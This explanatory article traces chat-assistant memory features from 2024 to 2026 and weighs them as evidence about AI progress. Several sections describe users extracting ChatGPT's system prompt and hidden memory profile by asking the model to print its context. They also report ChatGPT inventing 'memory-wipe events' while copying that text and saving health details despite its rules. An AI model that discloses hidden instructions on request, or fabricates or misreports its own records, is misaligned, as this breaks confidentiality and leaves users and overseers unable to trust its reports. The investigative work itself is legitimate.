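# Memory features in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 2024 to 2026, as evidence about AI progress

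## What does it mean for a chatbot to remember, and why would that bear on AI timelines?

Memory features let a chat assistant carry information from one conversation into later ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google launched several for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between 2024 and 2026. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), which announced the first, gives the example of a parent who mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish. When the parent later asks for help with the toddler's birthday card, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat.

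Memory features are ordinary consumer software that users can adjust or turn off. They interested AI forecasters because many of them had cited the lack of lasting memory as a reason to think human-level AI was still some way off. How much the launches weaken that reason depends on what an assistant keeps from a conversation and where it keeps it.

### Why a new chat starts from nothing

A chat assistant runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token at a time. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. What the model has learned is stored in its weights, an enormous collection of numbers. During training, a computer runs huge amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. After the company releases the model, conversations with users leave the weights unchanged.

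So suppose somebody spends Monday afternoon explaining their job to an assistant with no memory feature, and opens a new chat on Tuesday. Tuesday's model has the same weights as Monday's, and nothing else carries over. (The company may have swapped in a newer model overnight, but that one knows nothing about Monday either.)

Within a single chat, the assistant seems to remember because the software gives the model the conversation so far along with each new message. The text a model can read at once when it produces a reply is its context window, which is limited in size. Google's *Release Notes* for February 2025 list 32,000 tokens (about 50 pages) for ordinary Gemini users and 1 million tokens (about 1,500 pages) for paying subscribers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* from a year later list 256,000 tokens for ChatGPT's Thinking mode, half for input and half for output.

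When a chat becomes too long for the context window, the model can no longer read all of it at once. Since November 2025, Claude's software has summarised the earlier messages of very long chats, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. Late in such a chat, the model is working from a summary of the beginning, even though no memory feature is involved.

Before the user's first message, the company puts its own text in the context window, called the system prompt, which tells the model how to behave. In January 2026 OpenAI gave one of its models a more conversational personality by changing this text. Software can also search stored text for relevant passages when the user sends a message, and add them to the window. This is called retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

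The system prompt and retrieval change the model's input, while fine-tuning changes its weights through further training, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. A company can pursue the same behaviour either way. Study mode, a tutoring setting that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in July 2025, ran on custom system instructions. OpenAI warned that its behaviour could be inconsistent across conversations, and planned to train the behaviour into its main models once it had learned what worked best.

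### Where traces of old chats can persist

The simplest form of memory is a list of notes. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives the example "Remember that I don't own a car", a line the software saves and supplies to later chats. ChatGPT's saved memories, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, are also a list of notes. A user can read and delete each note, but deleting the chat a ChatGPT note came from does not delete the note.

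A synthesised profile is a summary of the user that a model writes from many past chats. It can include details the user never asked the model to remember. OpenAI calls the background process that does this in ChatGPT "dreaming". OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the aim of memory as letting new chats begin "from shared context rather than from scratch". A profile can cover far more than a list of requested notes, but it also relies more on the model's judgement, because the model has to choose what to keep from hundreds of conversations.

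Searchable transcripts avoid that choice by keeping the old chats word for word. Memory can then fail in the search rather than in the writing, because a remark from last spring helps only if the search finds it.

Connected accounts hold information that may never have passed through a chat, such as email, photographs and viewing history. Google writes in its paper on building Gemini's version that users who wanted flight details from an email used to tag Gmail explicitly in the request. Google's *Personal Intelligence* describes a newer arrangement, in which the software determines whether the user's instructions, past chats or linked apps would help with an answer. Android Authority (2026) stressed that it selects only the most relevant material instead of giving the model everything. This is still retrieval, over a wider set of documents.

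The remaining place is the weights, which past chats can reach slowly and indirectly. OpenAI may use what people give ChatGPT, including saved memories, to improve its models for everyone. Individuals can opt out, and the company does not train on the content of its Team and Enterprise customers. The result is a later model that all users share. It might write better lesson plans because thousands of teachers once asked for them, but that is very different from remembering that a particular teacher has 25 pupils and likes 50-minute lessons.

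### Updating text and updating weights

A little notation makes the difference exact. Let *w* stand for the model's weights, *x* for the user's message together with the rest of the current chat, *m* for the stored text about the past, and *y* for the reply. With a memory feature,

*y* = *f*(*w*, *x*, *m*)

where *f* is the computation the model carries out. (The reply usually involves some random choice among likely words, which makes no difference here.) After the chat, the software updates the stored text and leaves the weights alone:

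*m* → *m*′, while *w* → *w*

In weight-based learning there need be no stored text. The reply is *y* = *f*(*w*, *x*), and the experience goes into the model itself:

*w* → *w*′

The usual rule for such a change is *w*′ = *w* − *η*∇*L*(*w*). *L* measures how far the model's output was from the desired one, ∇*L* is the direction of change in the weights that increases this error fastest, and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. Subtracting moves the weights in the opposite direction, which reduces the error. Training repeats this step across a great many examples.

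When the store *m* is large, the software selects the part that seems relevant to *x* and the model reads only that part, so *r*(*m*, *x*) should replace *m* in the formula for memory features. The selected part has to share the context window with the conversation. Even if a company stores ten years of somebody's chats, each reply can draw on only the few pages that fit. Where a model writes the notes, the writing depends on fixed weights, just as the reading does. If the model misunderstands a correction, its note about the correction will probably contain the same misunderstanding.

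A manager asks an assistant for a weekly sales report and gets four paragraphs of prose. The manager then asks for bullet points, with the figures first and the action items at the bottom, and gets a version worth sending. What does the assistant retain from this exchange after the conversation ends?

A list of notes would gain one line, such as "prefers reports with figures first and action items last". A synthesised profile might fold the preference into a sentence about the manager's job, or leave it out as too minor. A transcript store would keep the rejected draft, the complaint and the accepted version in full. A connected email account would contain only the finished report, with no sign of the earlier objection. Updating the weights would make the model somewhat more inclined to put figures first when writing a report, but would leave no explanation that anyone could read on a settings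 page.

The following Monday, any of these changes might lead to the same correct report, so a demonstration of the assistant repeating a preference cannot show which kind of change took place. The differences appear when the task changes. If the manager asks for slides for the board, an assistant with a note about reports has to work out, with the same skill it had before, whether the note applies to slides. Changes to a model's weights also affect other tasks, and not always in ways anyone wants. The model may have started putting action items at the bottom of condolence letters, or it may have become better at organising business documents generally.

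Stored text can include worked examples, checklists and warnings about past errors, and a capable model may do a good deal better when given them. But the improvement lasts only as long as the software keeps supplying the text.

People can also move stored text from one model to another, which they can't do with learned weights. In March 2026 Google released a tool for users arriving from other assistants. The user pastes a suggested prompt into the old assistant, which writes a summary of what it has stored about them, and then copies the summary into Gemini. This works between rival companies because both assistants can use plain text. Stored text can also carry over when a company replaces its own model. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026 and let existing conversations continue on their successors. If the sales manager's correction had been stored only in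 GPT-5.1's weights, ChatGPT would have lost it when those models were withdrawn.

### Why forecasters care about memory

An AI timeline is a person's estimate of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) or transformative AI will arrive. AGI is roughly an AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, though definitions differ. Transformative AI is a looser term for AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some people state a timeline as a single year, others as a spread of probabilities over many years. A signpost is an event that someone has said should change a timeline if it happens.

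Lasting memory was a natural sign of AI progress to watch for, because many forecasters had named it, or the broader ability of continual learning, as something AI systems lacked. Continual learning means lasting improvement in a system's knowledge and skill from experience after its initial training. The form that matters most for the economy is on-the-job learning. New employees are often not much use in their first week, but become valuable over weeks and months as they make mistakes, are corrected and learn how the workplace runs. An assistant that begins every chat from nothing cannot improve this way, however capable it is at the start. Anyone who thinks this limitation is the main obstacle to AI doing whole jobs should shorten their timeline, perhaps by a lot, if they learn that a company has removed it.

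OpenAI told business customers that memory "can learn your style and preferences", and Google described a Gemini that draws on past chats as a thought partner "evolving alongside you". Both phrases fairly describe a growing *m*, but a reader thinking of the new employee could easily take them to be about *w*. That reading, like the name "memory" itself, can make it seem that the signpost has been passed.

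Whether memory features meet a forecaster's signpost therefore depends largely on how it was worded. "AI assistants will retain information between sessions" describes something ChatGPT began to do in 2024. "AI systems will get better at a job by doing it" is a harder standard to meet, and a forecaster who wrote only "memory" could have meant either. People who hold the second view also disagree about whether a system could meet that standard with good enough notes or would have to change its weights.

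### Launch dates, 2024 to 2026

An assistant's memory feature can have more than one launch date. OpenAI announced ChatGPT's saved memories on 13 February 2024, as a test with a small portion of users, but its later history, *Dreaming*, dates the first launch to April, when most subscribers to the paid Plus plan got the feature. Google's linking of Gemini to other apps also has two official dates. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) announced it on 14 January, while the app's release notes list it under 20 January. By March, according to Google's *Find out what’s new in the Gemini app in March's Gemini Drop* (2026), every Gemini user in the United States could use it for free.

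Paying customers generally got memory features first. Free users waited under two months for ChatGPT's chat history reference (its use of past chats beyond the saved list), nearly six months for Claude's memory, and more than a year for Gemini's use of past chats. Google relaunched the Gemini feature as "personal context" in August 2025 (9to5Google, 2025), at first for only one model and in selected countries (Google, *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*). It reached free users the following February, but not yet in Europe (9to5Google, 2026).

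| Date | Company | Feature | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 Feb 2024 | OpenAI | Saved memories (test) | A small portion of Free and Plus users |
| 29 Apr 2024 | OpenAI | Saved memories | Plus users outside Europe and Korea |
| 5 Sept 2024 | OpenAI | Saved memories | Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise users |
| 19 Nov 2024 | Google | Saved info | Gemini Advanced subscribers, in English |
| 12 Feb 2025 | Google | Past chats | Gemini Advanced subscribers, in English |
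| 13 Mar 2025 | Google | Saved info | Gemini users generally, in over 40 languages |
| 10 Apr 2025 | OpenAI | Chat history reference | Plus and Pro users |
| 3 June 2025 | OpenAI | Chat history reference (lightweight) | Free users |
| 11 Aug 2025 | Anthropic | Search of past chats | Max, Team and Enterprise plans |
| 13 Aug 2025 | Google | Personal context | Gemini 2.5 Pro users in selected countries |
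| 11 Sept 2025 | Anthropic | Memory | Team plans |
| 18 Sept 2025 | Anthropic | Memory | Enterprise plans |
| 23 Oct 2025 | Anthropic | Memory | Max plans, then Pro over two weeks |
| 14 Jan 2026 | Google | Personal Intelligence (beta) | AI Pro and Ultra subscribers in the US |
| 15 Jan 2026 | OpenAI | Improved memory for past chats | Plus and Pro users |
| 26 Feb 2026 | Google | Past chats | Free users outside Europe |
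| 2 Mar 2026 | Anthropic | Memory | Free users |
| Mar 2026 | Google | Personal Intelligence | All Gemini users in the US |
| 26 Mar 2026 | Google | Memory and chat import | Consumer accounts |
| 5 May 2026 | OpenAI | Memory sources | All consumer plans |
| 4 June 2026 | OpenAI | Rebuilt memory (dreaming) | Plus and Pro users in the US |
| 10 July 2026 | Anthropic | Updated memory | Claude users |
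| 25 Aug 2026 | Anthropic | Memory in Cowork, Claude's agent for longer tasks | Users of Cowork in the cloud |

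## What did ChatGPT remember in 2024 and 2025?

ChatGPT's first two memory features were saved memories, added in 2024, and chat history reference, added in 2025. The model wrote saved memories during a chat. Chat history reference supplied new chats with material from old ones, even when the model had never saved a memory of it. OpenAI published little about how either feature worked internally, and most of what outsiders know comes from users who got ChatGPT to print the text in its context window.

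### How ChatGPT saved a fact

A language model only produces text. Companies give it tools so that it can do other things, such as search the web. A tool is a program that the surrounding software runs when the model writes a message in a set format. ChatGPT saved memories with a tool named "bio".

The day after OpenAI announced saved memories in February 2024, Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, asked ChatGPT to show its system prompt from the beginning. The reply included OpenAI's instructions for saving memories. The model was to address a message to a tool called bio and write "whatever information you want to remember", which would then "appear in the model set context below in future conversations". The model set context was the part of the system prompt that held the notes.

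OpenAI's *Memory FAQ* gives the example of a user who writes "Remember that I am vegetarian when you recommend a recipe". The model reads this message along with the system prompt, which includes the instruction about the bio tool, and writes a short note to that tool. The engineer Eric Hayes tried almost the same request in April 2025 and got the note "Is a vegetarian", as he describes in *How ChatGPT Memory Works*. The software adds the note to the user's list and sends the model a confirmation. From September 2024 the user also saw the words "Memory updated" and could click through to the list.

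Three weeks later, the user opens a new chat and asks what to cook for six people. The software assembles the system prompt and copies the saved notes into a section called the model set context. The model reads the note that the user is vegetarian, then the question, and suggests a mushroom lasagne. In the notation used earlier, the first chat added a few words to *m* and did not change *w*. By 2025, each note also included the date the model saved it, as the security researcher Johann Rehberger found in *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, published on Embrace The Red.

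The user had limited the request to recipes, but Hayes's note left out that limit, so the model would also read that the user was vegetarian when helping with a spreadsheet. The software supplied the list to every chat instead of searching it for relevant notes, which was practical because the list was short. Users could reach a "memory full" state. By December 2025, paying subscribers could let ChatGPT move less important notes into the background.

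Choosing what to save was harder for ChatGPT. In Hayes's tests, it saved a note after "I'm a software engineer" but not after "I'm a climber", although it did after "Remember that I'm a climber". It also saved nothing when a message mentioned being a developer in passing before asking a programming question. Hayes suspected that the model judged an occupation more useful than a hobby, but a few single trials can't confirm that, since the same sentence might get a different result on another day. The checks for repetition were weak. When Hayes asked ChatGPT to remember 17 overlapping job descriptions, from coder to cloud engineer, it saved them all. It did refuse to save the contradiction that Hayes both was and was not a software engineer.

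When OpenAI rebuilt ChatGPT's memory in 2026, it acknowledged that the old system saved notes only during a conversation and needed strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The notes also became outdated. These problems follow from the design. The system did nothing between chats, so if a fact only became clear over several of them, there might be no single message that prompted the model to write it down. It also never reread its notes to correct them, so in September the note would still describe the July trip as upcoming unless the user had fixed it.

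Shlok Khemani, who spent a year reverse engineering the memory systems of ChatGPT and its rivals, had a similar note about an upcoming trip to Bengaluru. *Lessons from Studying Every Memory System* (Khemani, 2026) reports that ChatGPT was still adding the note to new chats long after the plan had lapsed. OpenAI also acknowledged that saved memories could contradict one another, in a passage quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works*. The refusal that Hayes saw evidently did not catch every case.

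### What the saved lists contained

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the ChatGPT data of 80 regular users, each with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The participants had requested copies of their data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated them. The researchers searched the files for the bio tool's confirmation message, then worked back to the note and the user's preceding message. They found 2,050 notes, from 65 of the 80 people.

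Only 84 of the notes, or 4%, followed an explicit request. The researchers found these requests by searching for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget", so they may have missed some. A larger audit, Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, found signs of a request in 0.6% of 12,112 notes from 766 people.

These figures are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of saved memories as details that users had "explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember", though the same help page later says that ChatGPT may also save things without a request. The figures fit better with OpenAI's remark about strong cues, since a statement like "I'm a software engineer" is a strong cue even though it isn't a request. The model also made no note after most messages. The conversations in which Dash and colleagues found notes contained 22,971 user messages, about eleven for every note, and this count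 excludes conversations in which the model saved nothing.

Garimella had GPT-5 label each note, and about 65% held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the user worked. For example, one recorded that the user was building a web app. Names appeared in 14.6% of the notes, and 5.8% identified somebody other than the user, such as a child or a coworker. Two contained login credentials that users had typed in while asking for help.

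OpenAI says on its help page that it trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks. The system prompt that Hayes extracted in April 2025 repeated this rule in capital letters and also told the model not to save short-term information, including current projects and wishes. Yet Dash and colleagues found health information in the notes of 35% of participants. They classed 52% of all notes as psychological, and the most common kind recorded what the user wanted or preferred. Some of these notes may be older than the rules, and users will have requested a few. Even so, the model seems to have followed the rules loosely.

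The percentages are rough. Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the notes, and when two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 by hand, its labels for personal data matched theirs 74% of the time on average. Garimella calls the other audit, which took a few hours with AI coding tools and cost under $10, a first pass. People who donate their chat logs to researchers may also differ from other users.

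To check the notes' accuracy, Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether each one followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the unsupported notes may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see. Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of the notes were directly grounded in what the user had written, but this figure is a less reliable guide. It appears to be the average share of a note's words that also occur somewhere in the user's messages and earlier notes, and in a long history many words will match by chance.

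One participant asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. The inference is probably right, but someone choosing a present for a teenager might ask for the same thing.

Both audits sorted notes by what they revealed about people, because the researchers were interested in privacy. Neither counted how many notes recorded a lesson about doing a task well, which would be better evidence of whether ChatGPT was learning. The published examples are mostly facts about the user. Both audits also looked only at notes saved with the bio tool, so their findings don't cover the feature that OpenAI added in April 2025.

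### The April 2025 launch

OpenAI announced on 10 April 2025 that ChatGPT's memory "now references all your past conversations". Plus and Pro subscribers got the feature first, except in the European Economic Area, the UK and some other countries. Rehberger guessed that data protection law explained the delay in Europe, because users could not inspect or export what the feature stored about them. On 3 June, free users began getting a lightweight version that drew on recent conversations. OpenAI said this version would give them "short term continuity", while paying users got a longer-term understanding.

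OpenAI described the new material only as "insights ChatGPT gathers from past chats". The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out enhanced memory for ChatGPT* pointed out that the company had not clearly explained how this differed from the 2024 feature or how the two worked together.

According to ChatGPT's help pages, a saved memory stayed until the user deleted it, but details from past chats could change as ChatGPT updated what was helpful to remember. If a user asked ChatGPT to forget something from an old chat, it might still come up for a few days. The delay suggests that software processed old chats in batches. OpenAI later confirmed that a background process had handled them, and called it the first version of "dreaming".

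Users could open saved memories on a settings page, but not this material. They could ask ChatGPT what it remembered, and several people worked out how to get a much fuller answer.

### What investigators extracted from the prompt

A model can copy out text in its context window if the user can get it to. In the spring of 2025, Rehberger asked ChatGPT for an outline of its system prompt, then for the contents of each section. The prompt had five more sections below the saved memories, all apparently created by OpenAI's software. The numbers in this table come from Rehberger's main account.

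| Heading in the prompt | What was under it |
|---|---|
| Model Set Context | Saved memories, with dates |
| Assistant Response Preferences | 15 notes on how the user liked answers, such as a preference for structured formats |
| Notable Past Conversation Topic Highlights | 8 summaries of subjects the user had returned to over months |
| Helpful User Insights | 14 facts about the user, such as name, city and occupation |
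| Recent Conversation Content | About 40 of the latest chats, each with a time, a summary of a few words and every message the user typed |
| User Interaction Metadata | 17 facts about the account and device, including screen size and the share of chats with each model |

The preferences, topics and insights together formed a synthesised profile, which evidently took a while to develop. A second account, which Rehberger had not used much until three or four weeks earlier, had no topic summaries and only "Nothing yet" under insights.

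Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, obtained a similar profile with a prompt that another user, Wyatt Walls, had shared. It described a birdwatcher in Half Moon Bay, California, who was particularly fond of pelicans and had tried prickly pear syrup. Many entries gave the months in which a subject had come up. The profile had already influenced an image Willison requested, though he did not realize it at the time. He had given ChatGPT a photograph of a dog and asked it to dress the dog in a pelican costume, and the resulting picture had a large "Half Moon Bay" sign in the background. When he asked why, ChatGPT replied that he had mentioned being there before.

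A model asked to copy text can also invent it. One of Rehberger's outlines listed three "memory-wipe events" that had never happened, which he thought ChatGPT had inferred from recent chats about memory. At other times, material from lower sections appeared among the saved memories. Willison's prompt also named four of the headings in advance, so their presence in the reply proves little.

The contents are better evidence. Both men write publicly, so a model might have learned their professions, or even about the pelicans, in training. It is much less likely to have learned about the prickly pear syrup or the age of Willison's ChatGPT account (237 weeks) that way. Rehberger also found the same overall structure in two accounts.

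Khemani described the same kind of profile in a mid-2026 talk. His had grown to 16 sections and almost 4,000 tokens, or about six pages, and he said ChatGPT revised it every few days. The style seems to have changed since the previous spring, when Rehberger and Willison found wordy sentences. Khemani's profile was packed with keywords that the model had to connect to the conversation.

The company had a financial reason to keep a profile short, because it paid for computing when it updated the profile and again whenever a model read it at the start of a new chat. Over 100 chats, a 4,000-token profile adds 400,000 tokens for the model to read.

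Khemani's profile listed trips to both Thailand and Turkey in 2025, on overlapping dates. He had used ChatGPT to help choose between the two countries, then gone to Thailand, and he has never been to Turkey. The old Bengaluru note was correct when the model wrote it and only later became wrong, but the Turkey entry was wrong from the start because the summary recorded a trip he had only considered as one he had taken. Automatic summaries saved users the work of keeping a list, but also gave them less chance to notice a mistake like this.

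### Could ChatGPT search old chats?

The investigators agreed that ChatGPT received a prewritten profile, but disagreed about whether it could also look up an old chat when a question called for it. Willison first assumed that it could, since retrieval was the obvious way to build such a feature. Rehberger had expected the same, but when he asked about very specific one-off conversations from roughly a year earlier, ChatGPT failed to recall them in all three attempts. Willison dropped his guess after reading Rehberger's results.

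About a week earlier, Hayes had inferred the opposite, that the software was searching an index of recent messages and, for older chats, an index of summaries. Hayes asked ChatGPT to quote past messages and checked the quotations against a complete log. They were correct for the current day, the day before, the previous week and two weeks back. For messages from three weeks back, ChatGPT got the subject and the gist right but made up the wording. It could also find a recent message from a description of its contents. *Field Notes from working with a Semi-Amnesiac Oracle*, by j0lian, also describes an "opaque retrieval system".

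Rehberger's findings can explain most of Hayes's results without assuming that ChatGPT searched old chats. If the prompt already holds every message the user typed in the last 40 chats, the model can quote those messages and find one by subject just by reading the prompt. For somebody who starts about three chats a day, 40 chats cover roughly two weeks. The profile preserves the gist of older chats but not the wording. The digest of recent chats left out ChatGPT's own replies, which would also explain why Hayes could not get accurate quotations of them. Khemani noticed the same omission in 2025, in an analysis quoted by Willison (2026) in *llm-memory*, a running collection of blog posts.

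When Hayes asked ChatGPT to list its recent message history, it listed fewer than ten messages, which doesn't fit the other details. The model may have listed only part of the history, or OpenAI may have been running different versions for different users.

Later evidence favours Rehberger. Manthan Gupta examined ChatGPT's memory in December 2025 and found that it used a digest of recent chats and did not search transcripts. Khemani also says that ChatGPT gained a tool for searching past conversations only in 2026. But three failed questions are a small test, and ChatGPT could also have failed them if it had a search tool that worked badly. All these investigators inferred the design from ChatGPT's outputs, and OpenAI could change it at any time without telling them.

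ChatGPT did not always use the facts in its prompt. The profile that Hayes extracted mentioned work on Solana, a cryptocurrency platform. But when Hayes asked ChatGPT which cryptocurrencies Hayes was interested in, one reply left out Solana and another named only Ethereum.

### What "all your past conversations" meant

OpenAI's phrase was roughly true in one sense, since any past chat could contribute to the profile. Rehberger thought this was because the software built the profile from all of a user's conversations over time. OpenAI's help page says there is no storage limit on what ChatGPT can reference from chat history.

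The evidence from 2025 suggests that ChatGPT could not consult every past chat, although most people who read that it "references all your past conversations" would expect it to. Someone with 1,000 chats averaging 1,500 tokens each would have 1.5 million tokens of conversation, and a profile the size of Khemani's would be less than 0.3% of that. The digest of recent chats adds more, but it includes only the user's messages, and each chat drops out after about 40 newer ones.

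Now suppose the same vegetarian never asks ChatGPT to remember anything. In January they mention being vegetarian halfway through a chat about camping stoves, and the model saves no note. For the next 40 chats or so, that message is in the prompt, so the model can take it into account when they ask for a recipe. After that, the user can still read the old chat but the model can't, so the fact is available to it only through the profile. The profile probably has a line about vegetarian food if they often ask about cooking, but may well leave it out if they mentioned it only once among hundreds of chats about Python code.

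After the April 2025 launch, the model most likely received a few pages of summary and some recent messages. A forecaster who took the announcement literally would have thought ChatGPT could already look things up across its whole history, an ability that by Khemani's account it gained the following year.

OpenAI described memory more cautiously in its help pages than in its announcement. *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* says that "ChatGPT doesn't retain every detail from past chats", and advises people to use saved memories for anything they always want it to remember. Someone with a nut allergy, for example, was still better off asking ChatGPT to remember the allergy and checking that a note had been saved.

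## What did OpenAI's 2026 rebuild of ChatGPT memory change?

On 4 June 2026 OpenAI began replacing ChatGPT's list of saved memories with a profile that a background process keeps rewriting. The process, called dreaming, had run since April 2025, but only alongside the list, because according to OpenAI it was "never sufficient as a standalone memory system". The new version works without the list. OpenAI's evaluations call the 2025 version Dreaming V0 and the 2026 version Dreaming V3, and its announcement does not mention any versions in between.

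OpenAI also doubled memory capacity for Plus and Pro subscribers, who got the new system first, but did not say how it measures capacity. Users could switch back to the old list in the settings.

### How dreaming revises a memory

The old system mostly just added each new note *n* to the store, so that *m*′ = *m* + *n*.

Dreaming works more like this:

*m*′ = *g*(*m*, *H*, *t*)

*H* is the user's chat history, *t* is the date, and *g* is the background process that reads many chats and writes a new version of the stored text. OpenAI has not said whether the process edits the previous version or starts again from the chats, so *m* may not belong inside the brackets. The formula includes the date because a memory can become wrong even when nobody has said anything new. *w* stays the same, as it did with the old notes.

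OpenAI's example is a trip to Singapore. Suppose that in May a user mentions an upcoming work trip there while asking about something else, and doesn't ask ChatGPT to remember it. The background process later reads that chat along with others and writes "You're going to Singapore in July". In June the user asks for an itinerary, and the model reads that line and plans for July weather. After the trip, the process changes the line to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". In August the user asks where to get dinner, and the model looks for restaurants near their home.

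OpenAI also shows what happens without the revision, using the example of a user back in California who asks for take-out that is still open tonight. ChatGPT reasons correctly from one outdated line of memory and replies that it is about 5:19 on Sunday morning in Singapore, suggesting McDonald's delivery and several 24-hour prata restaurants. With an up-to-date memory, it suggests places near Portola Valley for the evening of Saturday 30 May. At 5:19 on Sunday morning in Singapore it is 2:19 on Saturday afternoon in California, so the first answer may well have given the correct time, but for Singapore instead of California.

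OpenAI published these examples before July 2026, so they are illustrations rather than records of a real user's memory. They also don't show how the process decides that a trip has happened. A later chat about jet lag would be good evidence. But people cancel trips, so a process that relied on the date alone would turn some abandoned plans into false memories of travel, much like the holiday in Turkey that Shlok Khemani found in his older profile. These false memories would also be harder to notice than outdated plans, because "went to Singapore in July" looks like an ordinary fact, while "going to Singapore in July" is obviously out of date by September.

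### What users can see and change

The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel. In 2025, users needed special prompts to make ChatGPT show its profile of them. They can now see it on a page called the memory summary, where they can highlight a sentence and correct it, type a change into a box, or select "Don't mention this again".

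However, the page only summarizes the memory text available to the model. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the page can leave out details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary". Users can therefore check only some of what the background process has concluded about them, whereas the old list, though cruder, showed every saved note. A Sources link below a reply can show which past chat, file or email contributed to the answer, though it may not show everything.

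Removing a fact takes more work than correcting it. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but does not delete the source. To remove a fact completely, the user has to delete it from the summary and any saved memories, then delete every chat and uploaded file that mentions it, including archived chats. If the fact is also in a connected account, such as Gmail, they have to remove it there too. Deleting the whole memory leaves the chats in place, and if the user later turns memory back on, ChatGPT may write new memories from them. Dreaming has made the chats the main store, and the software can regenerate the profile from them.

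According to the same help page, ChatGPT also searches a user's history, but only when the context is likely to improve the answer. This fits Khemani's account that ChatGPT gained a search tool in 2026. A fact from an old chat could therefore reach the model through the profile or through a search, and OpenAI does not say which supplied the facts in its demonstrations.

### The reported scores

OpenAI compared the 2024 system (saved memories), the 2025 system (saved memories with Dreaming V0) and the 2026 system (Dreaming V3). It tested whether each could carry facts forward, follow preferences and stay current. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* and Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* give the same results for the 2025 and 2026 systems. The last column here is calculated from those results.

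| Goal | 2025 | 2026 | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 67.9% | 82.8% | 46% |
| Following preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% | 36% |
| Staying current over time | 52.2% | 75.1% | 48% |

The recall score was 41.5% in 2024, so it almost exactly doubled in two years. *ChatGPT Memory Gets a Major Upgrade* (Rocky, 2026) gives the 2024 score for following preferences as 31.4%.

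Between 2025 and 2026, ChatGPT's memory improved most at staying current, as one would expect from a system designed to fix stale memories, but it still failed a quarter of those tests. The new system did worst at following preferences, where it failed more than a quarter of the time. Those tests covered instructions ("don't bring up Stan again"), personal constraints (a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas should get vegetarian ones), and facts that imply a preference, such as living near San Francisco.

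Many real requests depend on several preferences. In another of OpenAI's demonstrations, a user planning a trip to Singapore likes wildlife photography, wants strong air conditioning and prefers quiet dinners. If ChatGPT had a 71.3% chance of following each preference, and the chances were independent, it would follow all three 36% of the time. The chances probably aren't independent, since a model that has found one relevant preference is more likely to have found the others. But ChatGPT may still do worse on a complicated request than the 71.3% score suggests.

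### What the tests measured

In OpenAI's clearest example, a user asks what they would need to buy to use TTL, which sets the flash brightness automatically, with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT lists the kinds of parts involved and says that the exact ones depend on the camera, housing and flash. With memory, it recommends a particular trigger and warns that a single trigger probably won't provide TTL for both of the user's flash models.

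The second answer is much more useful, but memory contributed only the names of four products and the fact that the user takes close-up photographs. ChatGPT got the compatibility details from websites, and its ability to compare them came from training. If the user had typed the same facts into the question, ChatGPT could presumably have given the same answer without memory.

The recall test consists of examples like this one, in which the model gets a prompt that requires a fact about the user and passes if its response uses the relevant context correctly. A score of 82.8% therefore roughly measures how often ChatGPT saved the user from repeating something. An assistant with a perfect score would be very convenient, but the score would not show that it had become any better at choosing camera equipment after helping with it fifty times. None of OpenAI's three goals covers that kind of improvement.

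OpenAI released something closer to it on 18 June, in its coding agent, Codex. The feature, Record & Replay, lets a user demonstrate a workflow once on a Mac, such as downloading a recurring report, and turns the demonstration into a reusable skill. The skill stores how to do a task rather than a fact about a person. However, the user has to choose to record the task, and OpenAI does not say that the skill improves with use.

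The memory scores are also hard to interpret because OpenAI published little about the tests. It did not say how many prompts the tests contained, whether the chat histories came from real users, how long those histories were, or whether people or a model graded the answers.

The most important omission is that OpenAI doesn't say which model answered the questions. A reply depends on both *w* and *m*, and OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's models several times between 2024 and 2026. If it tested each memory system with a model from the same year, some of the gain came from newer models, which would have used even the old notes better. If it used one model throughout, the gain came from the memory systems. OpenAI attributes the gains to dreaming, which may be mostly right, but readers can't check this without knowing which models it used.

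Training could also have contributed in another way. OpenAI writes that the model "is then rewarded" for using the context correctly. "Reward" is the usual term in reinforcement learning, in which training adjusts the weights to make rewarded answers more likely, though OpenAI may only mean that the answer gets a point. If OpenAI did train ChatGPT on similar examples, its models became better at using notes about any user. That training would have changed *w* for everyone, not separately for each user.

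The scores may miss some kinds of failure. As OpenAI describes it, the recall test checks whether ChatGPT uses a fact when the fact is needed. A system that mentioned the user's home town in every reply could do well on that test and still be very irritating. Simon Willison encountered a similar problem when ChatGPT added a "Half Moon Bay" sign to his picture of a dog. OpenAI also did not report how many statements in the new profiles were false.

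### Why cheaper dreaming reached more people

Dreaming takes far more computation than saving a short note during a reply. OpenAI has to pay for this background work on top of the replies, and ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, most of whom don't subscribe.

OpenAI says recent improvements cut the computing needed to provide dreaming to free users to about a fifth of what it had been. It says it can only now offer them a version that is both good enough and practical to run for so many people. It also credits the improvements for paying users' larger memories.

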